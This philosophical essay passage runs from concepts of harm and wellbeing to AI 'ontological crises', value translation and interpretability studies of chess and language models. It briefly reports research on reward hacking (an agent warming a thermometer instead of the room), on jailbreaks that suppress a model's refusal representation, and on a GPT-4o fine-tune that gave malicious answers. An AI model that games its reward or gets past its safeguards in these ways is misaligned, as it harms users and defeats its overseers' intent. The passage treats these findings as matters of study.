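| Criterion | Harm | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth reduction | Not so far, since the leading definitions use "bad state", "worse off" or "wellbeing" | Not so far, though hedonism might allow it |
| Secure reference | Passes for clear cases, such as broken legs | Passes for clear cases, less clearly for whole lives |
| No false non-negotiable commitment | Probably passes | Probably passes |
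| Lasting human purpose | Passes | Passes |
| Unity | Doubtful | Doubtful, and fails if Alexandrova is right |

The lack of a reduction matters less than it would for a concept in physics. As Johansson and Risberg point out, pain would matter just as much in ethics even if it explained nothing in metaphysics.

One could dispute the third row. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that "causing harm" implies by its meaning that an act is wrong unless something justifies it. If so, the error theorist's argument about wrongness would also apply to harm. But a falling boulder can harm a man as much as a person who pushes it onto him, and the boulder does nothing wrong. Raz might reply that he meant only human acts, but then the wrongness seems to come from a principle about what people may do to one another, not from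 the concept of harm. For wellbeing, the doubtful commitment is to a self that lasts through a whole life. That commitment is probably negotiable, since Parfit rejected such a self and still thought that lives could go well or badly.

Unity is the weakest point for both harm and wellbeing. If wellbeing splits into different kinds, harm probably will too, because the definitions of harm depend on how well someone's life is going. Suppose a woman takes a better-paid job with a long commute. She is more satisfied with her life than she would have been, but most of her days are worse. If these are two kinds of wellbeing and nothing determines how to weigh them, there may be no single answer to whether the job harmed her.

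## Artificial agents whose goals are stated in an outdated world model

The woman who took the job with the long commute can ask herself what she wanted from it. A machine programmed to raise her wellbeing has only its programmers' definition of wellbeing, written in terms of a particular model of the world. If a better model replaces that one and lacks those terms, the definition no longer specifies which outcomes count as success. Writers on artificial intelligence call this an *ontological crisis*.

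### A goal with nothing left to measure

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent that uses a model of its surroundings to predict the results of its actions. It also has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible state of that model, and it tries to reach states with high numbers. If it replaces the model with a better one, the utility function assigns no numbers to the new model's states. The agent can't plan until it has some way to translate the utility function to the new model.

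Suppose programmers want an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and they define temperature by the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, so if the agent adopts a quantum model, that model may not include them. Physicists found a broader definition of temperature when they needed one, but they could judge for themselves whether it suited their purposes.

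The programmers could instead reward the agent for a sensor reading, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the reading only stands in for what the programmers care about. An agent rewarded whenever a thermometer shows 20 degrees might warm the thermometer instead of the room.

In *General alignment properties* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner imagines an agent whose goal is to maximise diamond. It searches its fifty best hypotheses about the world for atoms arranged as diamond and adds up what it finds. Once those hypotheses describe a world without atoms, the total is zero whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to choose one plan over another. Diamond is a common example in this literature because, as *Ontology identification* explains, a crisp definition of it would avoid the difficulty of conveying complex human values, but the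 goal can still fail when the agent's world model changes.

### Four squares and five

De Blanc proposes translating each new state into old ones and valuing it accordingly. He tests this on an agent whose model of its corridor has four squares. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

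For each new square, the translation gives the probability that it corresponds to each old one. Writing φ(old | new) for that probability, the value of a new square is

U(new) = sum over the old squares of φ(old | new) × U(old).

To choose φ, de Blanc also needs a translation in the other direction, and he looks for the pair of translations that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions. For example, in the new model, an agent that moves right from the middle of the five squares will certainly reach new square 4. To make the same prediction through the old model, we first translate the middle square into old squares. In de Blanc's final figures, it is about equally likely to be old square 2 or 3, so a step right leads to old square 3 or 4. Translating back gives a 36 per cent chance of new square 4, a 50 per cent chance of new square 5 and a 14 per cent chance that the agent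 has not moved.

De Blanc measures the mismatch with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. When one outcome is certain, this is −ln of the probability that the translation gives it, which here is −ln 0.36, or about 1.0. A perfect prediction would score 0. His program adds up these scores for every square, both moves and the sensor readings, in both directions, and adjusts the translations to minimize the total. The best of ten runs gave the correspondence below. The last column applies it to a different goal, standing on the third of the four old squares.

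| New square | Old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, the method gives the middle square half the value of success, although no square had an intermediate value before. The programmers never chose this compromise, though it may be reasonable.

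De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical when there are many. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change too. He requires the translation to depend only on how the states behave, not on their labels. This makes sense for corridors, but a person in pain and a perfect actor might behave identically, and a translation based on behaviour could not then be used to determine which of them the old goal was about.

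The corridor example is also a very smooth reduction, closer to Newton's correction of Kepler than to the abandonment of phlogiston. *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers for usually choosing examples in which it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

### What people do when they learn physics

Turner thinks people handle such changes well. Physicists do not stop caring about their friends when they learn quantum mechanics, and children still care about animals after learning that animals are made of cells. He and Quintin Pope argued in an essay the same year that researchers should study how people form values before deciding how hard it is to give values to a machine.

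In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner argues that people can't have inherited a special procedure for preserving their values when their concepts change. Such a procedure would have to detect when someone was revising her concept of an animal, but each brain learns that concept for itself, and genes can't specify in advance which cells will carry it. For example, people blind from birth develop a very different layout of brain areas, yet they still care about other people. If Turner is right, people's values survive new theories because of how brains learn in general, and an artificial learner's goals might survive in the same way. One reader objected that genes could reach learned concepts indirectly, through older systems that regulate states of the body such as hunger. A machine could also learn in general ways and still differ from a brain in whatever keeps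 human values stable.

Wei Dai is much less confident. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Dai, 2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its model of the world contains coins, furniture and pets until a prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot crashes because its goal is defined in terms of a list of objects, and the new model contains only particles. Dai thinks human values depend on a similar everyday model, in which oneself, other people and mere matter are basic kinds of thing. In this model, a person's pain is like a label attached to that person, and physics has no such labels.

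Dai agrees with Turner that physicists keep the everyday model and turn to physics for particular problems, so they never have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. He even calls this clever, but he doubts that it would still work if there were a great many copies of one person, or minds that had merged without clear boundaries. Someone who believes in one vote per person would then have to decide how many votes the copies get, which is harder to put off than the question of what happened to Parfit's imaginary patient. Turner's examples don't help with this, because learning about cells doesn't change how many animals are in the house.

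Dai also takes seriously the possibility that no good translation exists. The everyday model evolved piecemeal, and people dislike basing morality on arbitrary choices, so every available translation might seem too arbitrary to accept.

Even the human examples are disputed. LessWrong's glossary entry *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear case, since a believer's goals may stop making sense. Dai thinks this is a mild crisis at most, because the former believer still believes in people and matter and has only stopped believing in gods. One of his readers suggested that it might be worse for someone who had always put pleasing God first, because they would now have to base every decision on preferences that had rarely affected their choices before.

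Another reader thought it much harder to cope with discovering that something valued is *not real* than that it is *not fundamental*. Pain may be like water, which is real even though it is made of smaller things. But a goal of protecting the village from witches can't be translated into the new world model, because witches don't exist.

### A rule for keeping one's values

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value that other thing in the same way. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and learn that it is the disordered motion of particles. He thinks they should conclude that warm water really is warm and go on valuing its warmth, rather than despair because warmth is not a basic feature of the universe.

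Yudkowsky admits that facts alone do not require this. Someone who no longer cared about warmth would be just as consistent as someone who valued the motion of particles. His argument is addressed to people who are still confused and who, on reflection, would probably not want to end up caring about nothing. It also uses the concept of "should", which may itself need rescuing. He grants that one could call this circular, but he considers it self-consistent. An error theorist about wrongness could accept the advice only as advice about what people would prefer.

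The rule allows people to give up some beliefs. Suppose they had decided that caloric made warmth valuable. When caloric turned out not to exist, they could look for the nearest substitute, perhaps electricity, and value that. Yudkowsky thinks they would do better to go back to their original feelings about warmth and start again. Likewise, someone who thought "good" meant "commanded by God" and then lost his faith could return to the concerns he had before adopting that theory.

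It is harder to say how far back to go. Yudkowsky observes that the Christian belief that God created all souls equal helped produce opposition to slavery. If we discarded every moral conclusion that people reached through a factual mistake, we might lose the principle that everyone has rights, but keeping them all would preserve many cruel ones. Arbital lists several places to draw the line without settling on one.

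The rule also gives little guidance when a concept splits. If people had valued the "heat" of fires and of chilli peppers as one thing, they would have to decide whether both still mattered once they learned that these were different. The judge with two standards of fairness faces a similar decision, and learning what fairness "consists of" would not show her how much weight to give each standard.

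### When one model's concepts translate into another's

The AI researcher John Wentworth calls a related difficulty the *pointers problem*. People's values concern things in their own models of the world, many of which they never observe directly. For example, a woman may want her dead grandmother's spirit to be at peace. An AI assistant trying to carry out her wishes would have to find what "spirit" refers to in its own model, and there may be nothing. If she also wants her children to be happy, the assistant's model may have no exact counterpart for happiness either.

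Wentworth writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that if a machine's model had no faithful counterpart of human concepts, nobody could get it to follow instructions as intended. Even a machine with the goal of keeping humans around would apply its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that fitted this concept and used fewer resources. Wentworth thinks such a mismatch is less likely than Yudkowsky does.

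In *Natural Latents* (2025), he and David Lorell prove that translation is possible under certain conditions. Take two agents who make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables. A hidden variable in one agent's model is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know the variable, one part of the observations tells us nothing more about the other parts.
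- **Redundancy.** We can work out the variable from any one part alone.

For example, suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 30 per cent of the time and the other half 70 per cent. Somebody draws a coin and tosses it 100 times. Once we know which kind it is, the first fifty tosses don't help us predict the last fifty. We can also identify the kind from either set of fifty alone, with fewer than two mistakes in a thousand. The kind of coin is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

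Suppose the other agent's model has no "kind of coin" but has some variable M that also makes the two sets of tosses independent. If M left the kind open, the first fifty tosses would reveal the kind and so improve our predictions of the last fifty. The two sets would then not be independent, so M must already determine the kind. The other agent can therefore translate "kind of coin" into its own terms. Wentworth and Lorell show that this still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee a translation.

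Nobody appears to have shown that harm or fairness meets these conditions. A broken leg might pass the test of redundancy, because we can infer the injury from an X-ray, a limp or what the patient says. But a slander that its victim never hears about leaves no trace in her body or behaviour, so that harm fails the test if we observe only those. On the counterfactual account, harm also depends on what would otherwise have happened, which may leave no trace anywhere. The theorem helps even less with fairness in the COMPAS dispute, where the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires, not about the figures. Yudkowsky's unnatural categories, whose boundaries depend on our values, raise the same difficulty.

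### Human concepts inside a chess program

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In a 2022 paper, Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested whether it had nevertheless acquired human concepts such as material advantage, threats and king safety. They used human definitions, many of them from the scoring rules programmers had written for Stockfish, another chess engine. They then tried to predict each concept's score for a position from a weighted sum of the activity inside AlphaZero's network, a method called *linear probing*.

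They could predict many of the concepts well, and AlphaZero acquired much of the basic knowledge in the first few tens of thousands of its roughly one million training steps. So a system can arrive at something close to human concepts without learning them from people. But humans and AlphaZero were trying to win under the same rules, and a player who ignored king safety would soon lose. No comparable rules force every intelligent system to keep track of fairness.

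Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did *not* already have, in a study that appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2025. They searched the network's activity for patterns that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that they could teach to an earlier version of the program through examples.

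Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four did better on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points. This suggests that people can learn concepts from a very different system, but there was no comparison group, and each player solved so few puzzles that the smallest gain was only about one extra correct answer. The grandmasters could also check a new idea by whether it won games, while someone who learned an unfamiliar concept of harm from a machine would have no such test.

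### Harm inside language models

Language models learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing, so they have had far more exposure to moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines two modestly sized models, one Llama and one Qwen, using a psychological theory that divides moral concern into several "foundations", including care versus harm and fairness versus cheating. Both models represented these foundations distinctly and in ways that broadly matched human judgements. When the researchers strengthened the activity linked to a foundation, the models' answers shifted accordingly. This is good evidence that such systems have some representation of harm and fairness, but because they learned from text written by people, they did not have to find these concepts independently, the way AlphaZero found king safety.

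But a system can have a concept without having a goal that uses it. AlphaZero represents the safety of the king, but its training rewarded it only for the results of games, so it will expose its king if that wins the game.

In a 2025 study, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal with different patterns of activity, even though developers train the models to refuse harmful requests. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern made a model treat harmless requests as harmful, while strengthening the refusal pattern made it refuse them without changing whether it represented them as harmful. Some tricks for getting forbidden answers worked by weakening the refusal pattern, while the model still represented the request as harmful. Further training to make a model comply with harmful requests also left that representation largely unchanged.

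A "harmful" request here is roughly one that developers want a model to refuse, such as a request for help with a crime. The study shows that a model can still recognise such requests after it has stopped refusing them. It doesn't show that the models could classify cases that involve a broader concept of harm, such as the widow's grief or the unheard slander.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws and not telling them about the flaws. The retrained model gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model almost never did. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class on security. The code was much the same in both versions, so the difference in behaviour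 seems to have come from whether the user was being deceived. To respond to that distinction, the model had to represent something like it.

Unlike de Blanc's agent, the language models in these experiments had the terms they needed, or something close to them, and training changed how they used those terms. Even if a programmer found a perfect counterpart of harm in a machine's model of the world, the programmer would still have to make the machine avoid harm.
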